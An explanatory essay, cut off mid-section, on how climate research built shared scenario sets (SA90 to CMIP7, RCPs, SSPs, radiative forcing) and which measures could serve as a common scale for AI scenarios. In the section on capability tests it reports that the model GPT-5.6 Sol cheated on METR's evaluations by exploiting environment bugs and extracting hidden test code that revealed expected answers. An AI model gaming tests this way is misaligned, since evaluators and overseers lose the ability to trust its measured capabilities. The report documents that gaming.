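# Climate scenario frameworks as a model and a warning for AI scenarios

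## What a scenario set is, and how climate research came to share one

A climate scenario describes how the world could develop over the coming decades, with enough numbers (population, energy use, greenhouse gas emissions) for a computer model to work from. For more than thirty years, climate researchers have shared small sets of these scenarios so that they can compare their results. Suppose one team estimates that wheat yields in a region will fall by 5 per cent by 2080, and another estimates 20 per cent. If the first team assumed 2°C of warming and the second assumed 4°C, a reader can't tell from the two numbers whether the teams disagree about wheat. Flood estimates are even harder to compare, because damage depends on rainfall and also on how many people and buildings are in the flood's path.

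People now ask whether advanced AI needs shared scenarios too, because forecasters, research institutes, companies and governments each write AI scenarios from their own assumptions and report different outputs, such as a date, a growth rate or a number of jobs. When two of these scenarios disagree, a reader cannot easily tell whether their authors disagree about AI or only made different background assumptions.

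### Scenario, forecast, projection, baseline, marker

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the newest climate scenarios, defines scenarios as "plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop", each resting on a coherent set of assumptions. For example, planners in an imaginary river town might use a scenario in which world population peaks in 2060, coal stays cheap, and carbon dioxide emissions double by 2100. A forecast is a claim about what is likely, such as that emissions have a one-in-ten chance of doubling. A projection is what a model produces from a scenario, for instance that if emissions double, the flood that used to come once a century will come every thirty years. The projection can be sound even if emissions never double, because it concerns only what follows from the assumption that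 they do.

The planners need more than one scenario. If they add a second in which emissions fall to zero and a third somewhere in between, and design the three to be used together, they have a scenario set. To find out how much a flood wall would help, they run the flood model once without the wall and once with it, keeping everything else the same. The scenario without the wall is the baseline against which they measure the wall's effect. In climate research, the baseline is often a world without climate policy.

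Five modelling teams given the same description, such as "population peaks, coal stays cheap", will produce five different emissions curves, because the words do not specify exact numbers. Detailed climate simulations take too much computer time for anyone to run all five, so the designers of the scenario set choose one team's version to represent the scenario for everyone. This version is called the marker, and choosing it does not imply that it is more likely than the others.

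Climate modellers are careful to distinguish projections from forecasts because, as the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, emissions depend on human decisions that are hard to predict. Over the past forty years, those decisions led to the Montreal Protocol (the treaty on ozone-destroying gases), fracking, cheaper renewable energy and the Paris Agreement, all of which affected emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to the new scenarios, on the grounds that estimating them takes subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. They still require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that it has a non-negligible chance of occurring, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Choosing the range of a set therefore requires a rough forecast of which outcomes are too unlikely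 to include.

### The IPCC, CMIP and integrated assessment models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, is a United Nations body founded in 1988 that assesses published research for governments. Of its three working groups, the first covers the physical science, the second covers impacts, and the third covers responses, which today mostly means cutting emissions. Its large assessment reports come out every five to eight years.

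The World Climate Research Programme organises the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments, so that differences in the results come from the models and not the inputs. ScenarioMIP, a group within CMIP, designs the scenario experiments.

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) supply the emissions figures. In *Scenarios*, a history of the IPCC's scenarios, Cointe (2022) describes them as complex numerical models of how environmental, human and technological systems interact. They share no underlying theory and mix economics, engineering and environmental science in different proportions. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report referred to about 30 of them, most from Europe, the United States and Japan.

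Scenario-based climate research has several steps, done by different people and often years apart. An IAM team starts with assumptions about population, income and technology and calculates energy use and land use, and from these, emissions. Climate modellers use the emissions, or the resulting concentrations of gases in the air, to calculate temperature and rainfall. Impact researchers combine that climate with population and income to calculate failed harvests or flooded homes. Mitigation researchers go back to the first step, add a carbon price or some other policy, and calculate what a lower emissions path would take. Unless they all agree on the scenario, a flood researcher can unknowingly combine the climate of a rich, coal-burning world with the population of a poor one.

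### From SA90 to the CMIP7 set

Researchers have replaced the shared set several times, usually in step with an IPCC assessment.

| Set | Published | Who made it | Scenarios | IPCC assessment report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | US and Dutch experts, for an IPCC working group | 4, plus a variant of the lowest | First (1990) |
| IS92 | 1992 | IPCC, with one US model | 6 | Second (1995) |
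| SRES | 2000 | IPCC writing team of about 50, with six modelling teams | 40 in 4 families; 6 for general use | Third (2001) and Fourth (2007) |
| RCPs | 2011 | Four IAM teams, one pathway each | 4 | Fifth (2013–14) |
| SSPs | 2017 | Researchers outside the IPCC's own process, with many models | 5 storylines; 5 core combinations with forcing levels | Sixth (2021–23) |
| CMIP7 set | 2026 | ScenarioMIP, with seven IAM teams | 7 | Seventh (due 2028 or 2029) |

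The IPCC produced its first set of scenarios quickly. According to its *Emissions Scenarios*, the 1990 chapter that presents the set, the working group on responses decided in January 1989 to develop three scenarios, partly for its own use and partly as "a first basis" for the other two groups. An expert group had drafts by May. In June an IPCC meeting in Nairobi asked for a fourth scenario, in which greenhouse gases would stabilise at a much lower level, and the experts later added a variant of it.

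They first decided when, if ever, all greenhouse gases together would have the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide: 2030 in the highest scenario, 2060 in the next, 2090 in the third, and never in the fourth. Then they used one American and one Dutch model to look for assumptions that would produce each result. They built versions of each scenario with low and high economic growth and averaged the two. Annual emissions in 2100 were 22.4 billion tonnes of carbon in the highest scenario and 2.7 billion in the fourth, compared with about 6 billion in 1985.

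Climate modellers received these as Scenarios A to D, and the experts' "2030 High Emissions" had become "Business-as-Usual". The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios from the Response Strategies Working Group*, the summary in the 1990 climate science volume, gives all four the same economic growth and the same population, which approaches 10.5 billion in the second half of the twenty-first century. Only technology and environmental controls differ. That was enough for a climate model but little help to someone studying hunger, who would want to know how a given warming affects a richer world and a poorer one.

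In 1991 the IPCC asked for an update, and the six IS92 scenarios followed a year later. Cointe cites the later judgement that they were groundbreaking as the first global scenarios with estimates for the full suite of greenhouse gases. Their projected carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2100 ranged from 4.6 to 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon, or from a third below the 1990 level to six times above it.

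An IPCC review in 1994 told analysts to use the whole range of IS92 scenarios, but many studies used only one, IS92a, and labelled it "business as usual". In the report that introduced the next set, the IPCC objected that IS92a was in the middle of the range for global population, economic growth and carbon dioxide emissions but not for some of its regional assumptions, and that being in the middle did not make it the most likely outcome. The 1994 review also criticised all six scenarios for leaving a large income gap between rich and poor countries. After a century, income per head in developing countries reached only 17 to 26 per cent of the level in industrial ones. The collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had also cut emissions in a way that none of the scenarios reflected.

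The replacement, which the IPCC commissioned in 1996 and published in 2000, takes its name from its report, the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Its writers began with stories and came to the numbers afterwards. The IPCC's *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines and Scenario Families* sets out the four:

- A1: very rapid economic growth, a population that peaks in mid-century, and regions that grow more alike. It comes in three versions, one heavy on fossil fuels, one mostly without them, and one balanced.
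- A2: self-reliant regions, slower and patchier growth per head, and a population that keeps rising.
- B1: the same population as A1, with a shift towards services, information and clean technology.
- B2: local solutions to environmental and social problems, with intermediate growth.

None of the four storylines includes any policy aimed at climate change, because the writers' instructions ruled that out. Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 quantified scenarios, which the writers declared equally sound. The writers picked one marker per family and later added two illustrative scenarios for A1, for six in all. (Cointe counts all six as markers.) The six models disagreed even on emissions in 1990 and 2000, so the writers adjusted every scenario to the same starting figures, a step now known as harmonisation. The IPCC's reason was that a primary purpose of emissions scenarios is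 "to enable coordinated studies" of climate change, its impacts and the options for limiting it.

The coordination nearly failed because of timing. The IPCC approved the SRES report in March 2000, too late for climate modellers to run the final scenarios for the 2001 assessment report. To give them time, it had released draft markers in 1998. According to the IPCC's *The Scientific Basis*, the climate science volume of that assessment, most modelling groups still had time and computing power for only two, A2 and B2. The drafts of three of the four markers were close to the final versions, but for B1 the warming by 2100 differed by almost 20 per cent. The volume also includes results for IS92a, by then nine years old, so that readers could compare the new projections with those of the previous report.

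After 2006 the IPCC left scenario writing to researchers outside its own process, and they split the task. Climate modellers first got the four representative concentration pathways (RCPs), each named for the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other factors trap in 2100. Because each came from a different model, the RCPs formed a set only in their levels of trapped energy. The National Research Council's *Describing Socioeconomic Futures for Climate Change Research and Assessment* (2010) reports that Jae Edmonds, one of the modellers involved, pointed out at a workshop that the highest pathway need not have the highest population or income of the four. The five shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) came later and supplied the storylines that the RCPs lacked.

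Several IAM teams worked on each scenario in the 2026 set, which runs from "High" to "Very Low". The markers in the dataset *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026) come from seven models. A Maryland-based team's model supplied the highest marker, and a Potsdam team's model supplied the lowest.

### What sharing bought

Before SRES, impact researchers shared climate scenarios but little else. The IPCC (2007) found that, around 2001, most studies of impacts and adaptation used a climate scenario, but very few paired it with matching assumptions about society or land use. SRES offered both from a single source. In a survey of 17 chapters of the 2007 report, most impact studies used SRES-based scenarios in five chapters, and a large minority did so in eleven. These studies mostly used the climate scenarios without the storylines.

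The RCPs and SSPs went further. In *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework*, O'Neill, Carter and colleagues (2020), several of whom had helped design the framework, counted more than 1,380 analyses that used the SSPs, over 700 of which combined them with RCPs. More than 890 papers used the SSP population figures. These counts measure use, and a paper can use a shared scenario without anyone comparing it with another paper.

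Still, particular cases show the benefit. *Water quality management could halve future water scarcity cost-effectively*, a study of China's Pearl River Basin, uses three futures for 2050: low forcing with the middle-of-the-road storyline SSP2, high forcing with SSP2, and high forcing with SSP5, a storyline of fast growth on fossil fuels. Only the climate differs between the first two, and only society between the last two, so the researchers can separate the two effects. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change*, a study of nutrient pollution in the Baltic Sea, includes the same two high-forcing futures. Although the teams worked separately on different problems, readers can compare the studies to see what fossil-fuelled growth would do to water in two very different places.

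Larger syntheses also depend on common storylines, which let researchers compare the effects of warming with those of social and economic conditions. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which global exposure to combined risks in water, energy and land roughly doubles between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubles again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure is 8 to 32 times greater in SSP3, a storyline of rivalry between regions, than in the sustainable world of SSP1.

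A shared future need not be a likely one, however. Both water studies pair the highest RCP with SSP2, and O'Neill and colleagues note that several models could reach that much forcing only under SSP5. (They add that the mismatch matters less for studies that look only a few decades ahead.)

The three working groups also benefited unequally. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the shared climate runs formed the backbone of the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report. The volume on impacts used them less, because impact researchers had to wait for the climate results and many of their papers were not ready. Researchers had again favoured one scenario, as they had with IS92a. By O'Neill and colleagues' count, more studies had used RCP8.5, the highest of the RCPs, than any other pathway, 29 per cent of the total.

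## Radiative forcing as the common scale of climate scenarios

RCP8.5, the most widely used of the RCPs, is named for the radiative forcing it reaches by 2100, about 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other factors have caused since about 1750. A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre is roughly equivalent to one LED bulb burning day and night on every square metre of the planet. Emissions change the concentrations of gases in the air, which changes the forcing, which in turn leads to warming and its impacts.

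### The chain, worked for RCP8.5

Oceans, soils and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and the amount they absorb changes as the planet warms, so converting emissions into concentrations requires a model of the carbon cycle. The four IAM teams behind the RCPs used different versions of MAGICC, a simple climate model, which could have accounted for part of the gap between two pathways. Meinshausen, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *The RCP greenhouse gas concentrations and their extensions from 1765 to 2300*, therefore ran all four sets of emissions through a single version, which they tuned to the middle of the range of more complex models. They also adjusted the emissions to the same figures for 2000 to 2005 and phased out most of the adjustments by 2050. RCP6.0 changed most, with its 2005 total rising by 11.5 per cent, because its team had started from a much lower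 figure for carbon dioxide from land use.

For carbon dioxide, the step from concentration to forcing is one line of arithmetic. The IPCC's Third Assessment Report used this approximation:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C is the concentration, C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration and ln is the natural logarithm. The IPCC's *Annex II* (2013), a set of data tables from the Fifth Assessment Report, puts C₀ at 278 parts per million (ppm). Scepticwatch's *Detection and Attribution of Climate Change* (2014), a blog post that reproduces part of the same assessment, gives 936 ppm for RCP8.5 in 2100. The ratio of the two is 3.37, its logarithm is 1.214, and 5.35 times that is 6.49 watts. The annex lists the same forcing for carbon dioxide in this pathway, so the blog post's concentration is consistent with it.

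Forcing rises with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, so each extra tonne in the air adds a little less forcing than the one before. Going from 278 to 378 ppm adds 1.6 watts per square metre, while going from 836 to 936 ppm adds only 0.6. Every doubling adds the same 3.7 watts per square metre.

Carbon dioxide thus accounts for about three-quarters of the 8.5 watts. Methane supplies the next largest share, since its concentration in RCP8.5 more than doubles between 2000 and 2100. The IPCC tables allow a rough budget:

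| Cause | Forcing in 2100 under RCP8.5 (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 6.49 |
| Methane | 1.08 |
| Ozone in the lower atmosphere | 0.60 |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.49 |
| Industrial gases containing fluorine, chlorine or bromine | 0.33 |
| Ozone in the stratosphere | −0.08 |
| Aerosols (fine particles such as sulphate and soot) | −0.12 |
| Sum | 8.79 |

The sum is rough because the rows come from different methods, and some use a baseline of 1850 instead of 1750. The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is also approximate, and estimates of the pathway's forcing vary by method. The published RCP data imply 7.97 watts in 2100, and the climate models that ran RCP8.5 averaged 7.1 watts for the decade around 2090, with a spread of about 0.9 either way.

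The next step, from forcing to warming, is much less certain. Climate sensitivity is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans have caught up, and Meinshausen and colleagues set it at 3°C. Since a doubling adds 3.7 watts per square metre, 8.5 watts would eventually bring nearly 7°C. Their best estimate for RCP8.5 in 2100 is 4.5°C, because the oceans would still be taking up heat. For RCP2.6 it is 1.5°C. The complex models they imitated had sensitivities from 1.9°C to 5.7°C, so two models given the same forcing can produce very different warming. These differences become visible when every modelling centre runs the same pathway.

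Impacts come last, and forcing covers only the climate side of them.

### Four levels from 324 scenarios

When the IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios, researchers needed pathways for climate models quickly, so they chose them from existing work. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) gives the criteria they used. The set had to be compatible with the whole range of published scenarios, with and without climate policy. The forcing levels had to be far enough apart for climate models to produce distinguishable results, and each scenario needed data on every gas, on particles and on land use. The researchers also wanted an even number of scenarios, because users tend to treat the middle one of an odd number as the best estimate, much as they had done with IS92a.

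The pathways were chosen from 324 scenarios, of which 32 met the criteria and had data in the required format. An IPCC expert meeting discussed the choice in September 2007, and modelling teams and users took part in an open review. A separate committee assessed the two candidates for the lowest pathway, 2.6 and 2.9 watts per square metre.

| Pathway | Carbon dioxide in 2100 (ppm) | All forcing expressed as carbon dioxide (ppm) | Shape | Team |
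|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 421 | about 490 at its peak, before 2100 | Peaks near 3 watts, then declines | Netherlands |
| RCP4.5 | 538 | about 650, once stable after 2100 | Levels off | United States |
| RCP6.0 | 670 | about 850, once stable after 2100 | Levels off | Japan |
| RCP8.5 | 936 | above 1,370 in 2100 | Still rising | Austria |

The third column, usually called the carbon dioxide equivalent, is the amount of carbon dioxide that would produce the same forcing by itself. Putting those figures into the formula gives 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts. These match the pathways' labels except for the lowest, which is named for its forcing in 2100 rather than its peak.

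"Representative" in the RCPs' name meant representative of the published literature. For carbon dioxide from energy and industry, RCP8.5 was at the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy, and RCP2.6 was below the 10th percentile of scenarios with it. These percentiles compare published scenarios by their emissions and do not measure how likely each one is, a distinction that mattered in the later dispute over RCP8.5. At the National Research Council workshop, some doubted whether any 2.6 scenario was reasonable, since the models could reach it only if every assumption in the scenario held.

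### Starting in the middle

In the older process, each group of researchers waited for the previous group to finish. Moss and colleagues illustrate the delay with the SRES scenarios. The first climate results based on these scenarios reached the IPCC's 2001 assessment, but the IPCC could not assess a fuller set, together with the impact studies that relied on it, until 2007. By then researchers had run the scenarios on a new generation of climate models, so the 2007 report combined new climate projections with impact studies that used older ones.

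Moss and colleagues describe a "parallel process" that starts with radiative forcing instead. Once researchers had agreed on four forcing levels and a pathway to each, climate modellers could start their simulations. Meanwhile, IAM teams would write new storylines and work out which kinds of society could lead to each level. Finally, researchers would match the societies to the finished climate runs.

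This works only because a climate model can run on concentrations, some emissions and a map of land use for each year, without any explanation of what caused them. The RCPs supplied all these inputs before researchers had agreed on population or income assumptions.

Using only a few well-separated pathways also saved computing time. The four pathways hardly differ before about 2035, so the modellers planned to run only RCP4.5 for near-term projections, at higher resolution and with more repeat runs to show extremes better.

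The plan shortened the wait for climate modellers more than for anyone else. Much of the new research was expected in time for the 2013–14 assessment, but the finished SSPs came out in 2017, so for several years impact researchers had new climate projections without matching socioeconomic scenarios. Some of the SSPs also turned out to be incompatible with some forcing levels. Jae Edmonds had anticipated this at the workshop, when he suggested that 8.5 W/m² might need a more tightly specified future than 2.6.

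### What lets one number do the job

Radiative forcing measures different influences on the climate in the same unit. Methane stays in the air for about a decade and carbon dioxide for far longer, while sulphate particles cool the planet and wash out within days, so there is no obvious way to add a tonne of one to a tonne of another. But each changes the planet's energy balance, and these changes, measured in watts per square metre, can be added and subtracted. Two scenarios with different mixtures of gases can therefore have the same total forcing.

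Scenarios with the same forcing label match only approximately. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, Hausfather (2026) ran RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 through the same simple climate model. Warming in 2100 reached 4.9°C under RCP8.5 and 4.6°C under SSP5-8.5. RCP8.5 has lower carbon dioxide emissions but warms more because it assumes considerably more methane and nitrous oxide.

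Measurements also anchor the scale, at least for the long-lived gases. Meinshausen and colleagues compiled a record of carbon dioxide concentrations back to 1765 from Antarctic ice and, for recent decades, air samples. Anyone can put those concentrations into the formula to see where the world stands relative to a pathway. The effect of aerosols is much harder to determine. The IPCC tables put it at −1.17 watts in 2000, give or take 0.28, when the net total was only about 1.5. Even for 2010, which had already passed when the tables came out, the IPCC's historical estimate of total forcing is 2.25 watts and the RCP figures are about 1.8, partly because the two treat aerosols differently.

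The scale also connects to physics that every modelling centre shares. Most climate models receive concentrations and calculate the forcing themselves, so their totals for RCP8.5 differ. But warming by 2100 increases with each of the four levels, so a reader can tell from the label alone which of two studies assumed the hotter world, something they could not learn from a label such as "rapid growth".

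Finally, a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on total forcing wherever it is emitted, because it mixes throughout the atmosphere. The designers of the RCPs could therefore set a global forcing level without first agreeing which countries would burn the coal or pay for the cuts. Those questions are among the most contentious in climate politics, and the parallel process let researchers leave them until later.

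### Where the number breaks down

Starting from forcing levels lets researchers leave society until later, but a forcing level reveals almost nothing about the society that produced it. At the 2010 workshop, Tom Kram presented a comparison of published scenarios. Population correlated very little with forcing, and nearly any reasonable population path could go with nearly any emissions outcome. Scenarios across the full range of economic growth reached every forcing level except 2.6 watts per square metre, which appeared only in the lower part of the growth range. Energy was the exception, since scenarios reached 8.5 watts per square metre only by burning large amounts of fossil fuel.

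Participants warned that this was a first pass. Most of the scenarios used population figures close to the United Nations' middle projection, so they could show little about the effect of population. Still, the broad result suited the parallel process, which depends on many societies being able to reach the same forcing level.

The difference between two RCPs does not measure the effect of climate policy, because the four RCPs came from different models with different assumptions. For this reason, Moss and colleagues warn against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three. Suppose a study finds that crop losses are 10 percentage points higher under RCP8.5 than under RCP4.5. That gap is an estimate of the effect of a hotter climate, and it cannot be attributed to a carbon price.

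Land use shows the same problem. Forests expand in RCP4.5, while cropland and pasture expand in RCP2.6. Kram found that forest cover varied more between models than between forcing levels. Land cover changes how much sunlight the ground reflects, but the forcing totals used to label the scenarios exclude this effect, along with that of mineral dust. A study of a region where forests expand in RCP4.5 therefore depends on one team's assumptions about forestry as well as on a forcing of 4.5 watts per square meter.

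Aerosols do not follow the order of the RCP labels either. In the IPCC tables, the models' average sulphate load in the air in 2050 is higher under RCP6.0 than under RCP8.5, and their average soot load is higher under RCP4.5 than under RCP8.5. Different groups of models ran each pathway, so small gaps may mean little. These particles stay near their sources, so they can affect a city's air and rainfall in ways that a global average doesn't show. All four RCPs also assume that air pollution controls tighten as incomes rise.

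An RCP's label describes its forcing in 2100 and can mislead about the decades before. According to the IPCC tables, RCP6.0 and RCP2.6 both have 2.52 watts per square metre of forcing in 2030, and RCP4.5 has more than either. RCP6.0 overtakes RCP4.5 only after 2060. A port authority planning for 2050 that chose RCP6.0 over RCP4.5 to be cautious would be planning for slightly less forcing.

Radiative forcing does not measure how vulnerable people are to the warming. The imaginary river town of the previous section could face the same flood with strong defences, savings and a working government, or with none of them, and the forcing would be identical. Kram suggested that impact researchers map two or three levels of vulnerability against several strengths of climate change, which in effect adds a second scale. The SSPs became the shared way of doing this.

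### Why the newest scenarios dropped the labels

The seven CMIP7 scenarios no longer have a forcing level in their names. They are named after the course their emissions take, for example "High", "Medium" and "Very Low". Hausfather calls the old style of name somewhat enigmatic, with good reason, since "SSP2-4.5" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know both numbering systems.

Modellers have also changed how they run the scenarios. In earlier rounds, the main experiments gave every climate model the same concentrations, so all the models running RCP8.5 had 936 ppm of carbon dioxide in 2100. (CMIP5 offered runs from emissions as an option.) This made the models easy to compare, but it hid uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans and forests will go on absorbing. In CMIP7, models with their own carbon cycle will start from carbon dioxide emissions and calculate the concentration themselves.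 Hausfather calls this a significant improvement because the range of projected warming will now include uncertainty about the carbon cycle. Modellers will still set the concentrations of methane, nitrous oxide and the halocarbons, a group of industrial gases, in advance.

A forcing label fits this arrangement badly. Suppose two models run the same scenario, but the forests in one absorb less carbon, so it ends with 10 per cent more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. By the formula, that adds 0.5 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. The same scenario would then have a different forcing in each model, and no single number could name it. When two models disagree about warming, researchers will also have to work out whether the cause is the carbon cycle or the response to forcing, because this arrangement does not separate them as the older design did.

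The new names are also harder to compare across sets, because "High" means only the highest scenario in its set. Hausfather's simple model puts warming in 2100 under the new "High" at 3.3°C, less than the 3.7°C it gives for SSP3-7.0, the second-highest of the main scenarios in the previous set. The label 8.5 referred to the same nominal forcing level in 2011 and 2017, but "High" may not mean the same level in 2033 as in 2026. Hausfather explains the new scenarios by pairing them with old ones, "Medium" with SSP2-4.5 and "Low" with SSP1-2.6, so forcing levels are still used to compare the sets.

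## Candidates for a common scale in AI scenarios

Hausfather could match the new climate scenario "Medium" with the older SSP2-4.5 because researchers can calculate the radiative forcing of both. Researchers can't match AI scenarios this way because scenario writers have not agreed on a quantity to compare. Some scenarios describe the future by the computing power behind AI systems, others by test scores, the share of work that AI does, or economic growth.

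These quantities form a chain much like the one from emissions to warming. Companies spend money on chips, the chips train and run AI systems, the systems become able to do more tasks, people put them to use, and output, wages and jobs change. Radiative forcing, in the middle of the climate chain, works as a common scale because it puts different causes into one unit, its current level is roughly known from measurements, and every modelling centre uses much the same physics to calculate the warming it causes. A scale for AI would need the same three properties.

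### Computing power

Compute, the number of calculations used to train or run a system, is AI's closest equivalent to tonnes of carbon because researchers can count it in one unit across companies, countries and chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. It also estimates that a training run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, should be feasible by 2030.

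More compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models, but a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If training compute and algorithms both keep improving at recent rates, effective compute will grow about elevenfold a year. Training compute also leaves out the compute that models use while answering, which developers have increased since 2024 so that models can reason for longer.

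*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, runs the whole way from effective compute to economic output. Its developers call it an integrated assessment model, like the climate models of that name. It has three linked modules:

- **AI development.** Spending on chips, factories, data centres and research becomes a stock of effective compute. Expanding quickly costs extra.
- **Automation.** Compute for training and compute for running systems together determine what fraction of tasks AI can do, and how much digital labour is available for each.
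- **The wider economy.** Human labour, digital labour and capital produce output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

The last step creates a feedback loop, because a richer economy can afford more compute, which automates more tasks. Users can change the settings in an online version and see how investment, automation and growth change.

The automation module shows why compute falls short as a common scale. Users of the module choose how much compute it would take to automate everything, so two users who agree on the compute available in 2035 can still project very different economies. No measurement yet shows which is right. In the forcing formula, by contrast, the coefficient comes from physics rather than the modeller's choice.

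*GATE* also simplifies by treating algorithmic progress as a single number and leaving out the supply of training data. Its list of tasks is fixed, so AI never creates new kinds of work. Displaced workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. A single benevolent planner chooses every investment to maximise consumption over time. This avoids the need to guess how the market for AI will be organised, but it does not describe competing companies.

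### Tests of what AI can do

Tests of the systems themselves come further along the chain. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* outlines the procedure. Testers give a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a full day, record how consistently it finishes each one, and calculate the time horizon from the results. Hours are easy to grasp because a planner can picture an assistant that handles two-hour jobs but not two-day ones.

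In June 2026 METR (2026), the non-profit research group that runs these tests, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three answers.

| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, some of its intermediate submissions contained exploits that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

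None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

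The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so that gap equals more than a year of progress. By contrast, the two estimates of radiative forcing for 2010 differ by only about a quarter.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The scale is meant to show where a model stands on that trend, but METR had to use the trend to interpret the model.

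Earlier estimates were more reliable. For an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged this to be on trend. Estimates become less reliable as models approach the longest tasks in the suite, and METR treats those above 16 hours as unreliable in its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are expensive to create and to time.

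Another weakness is that evaluators can depend on a developer for access to its model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results. According to METR, the review did not change its conclusions, but readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. By contrast, any laboratory with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

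Even a dependable time horizon would provide little information about the economy. The tasks are nearly all software tasks, a 50 per cent success rate is too low for most employers, and there is no accepted formula for converting hours into jobs or output.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, so it depends less on any one kind of task. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners do when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a record score of 167 in September 2026. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year.

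The index is much steadier than the time horizon. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a difference of less than two weeks of progress. But another four years at 14 points a year would take the record to 223, and nobody could tell from that number which jobs an AI system could do. A point has no meaning outside the index, and abilities that no benchmark covers do not affect the score.

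The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) started from human abilities instead. Its AI Capability Indicators consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers what AI mastered long ago, and at level 5 AI can do everything people can do in the area the scale covers. The OECD compares AI with people because benchmark results mean little to non-specialists, and even researchers are unsure how they relate to real-world performance.

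In the latest ratings, AI is at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. It is at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. These ratings describe the best systems of November 2024, almost two years ago.

The OECD's levels are easy to read but hard to calculate with, because they rank abilities without measuring the distance between them. A gain of one level in language therefore cannot offset a loss of one level in robotics. Each rating also reflects the best system in its area, so the nine ratings together do not describe any existing system. In creativity, for example, the OECD's example for level 3 is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while typical language models are at level 2.

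Experts use their judgement to decide what belongs at each level, and the scales are sometimes inconsistent with each other. Language models often state false things confidently, which is called hallucination. On one scale, this problem is solved only at level 5, while another puts the ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and expects many researchers to dispute its ratings.

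*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the indicators to build four scenarios for the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, all nine ratings stay where they are. If it continues, six reach level 4 and the other three reach level 3. The levels show which abilities improve, but they are coarse. For example, the stalled and slowed scenarios differ on only four of the nine scales.

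The OECD has also started to connect the levels to employment. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that a new index compares the levels with what different occupations require. Even if such an index shows that AI could do much of a job, employers may not use AI for it.

### What AI can do and what it does

Suppose AI becomes able to do half of all cognitive tasks, such as reviewing contracts, writing software and answering customers. AI would do 10 per cent of cognitive work if people used it on 20 per cent of the occasions when they could, and 40 per cent if they used it on 80 per cent. Any capability test would give the same score in both cases.

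*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of the US economy to 2030 around this multiplication. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 per cent of workers. The imaginary AI that can do half of cognitive tasks would therefore do about 6 per cent of all work at low diffusion and 25 per cent at high diffusion.

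Five paths describe AI in each scenario:

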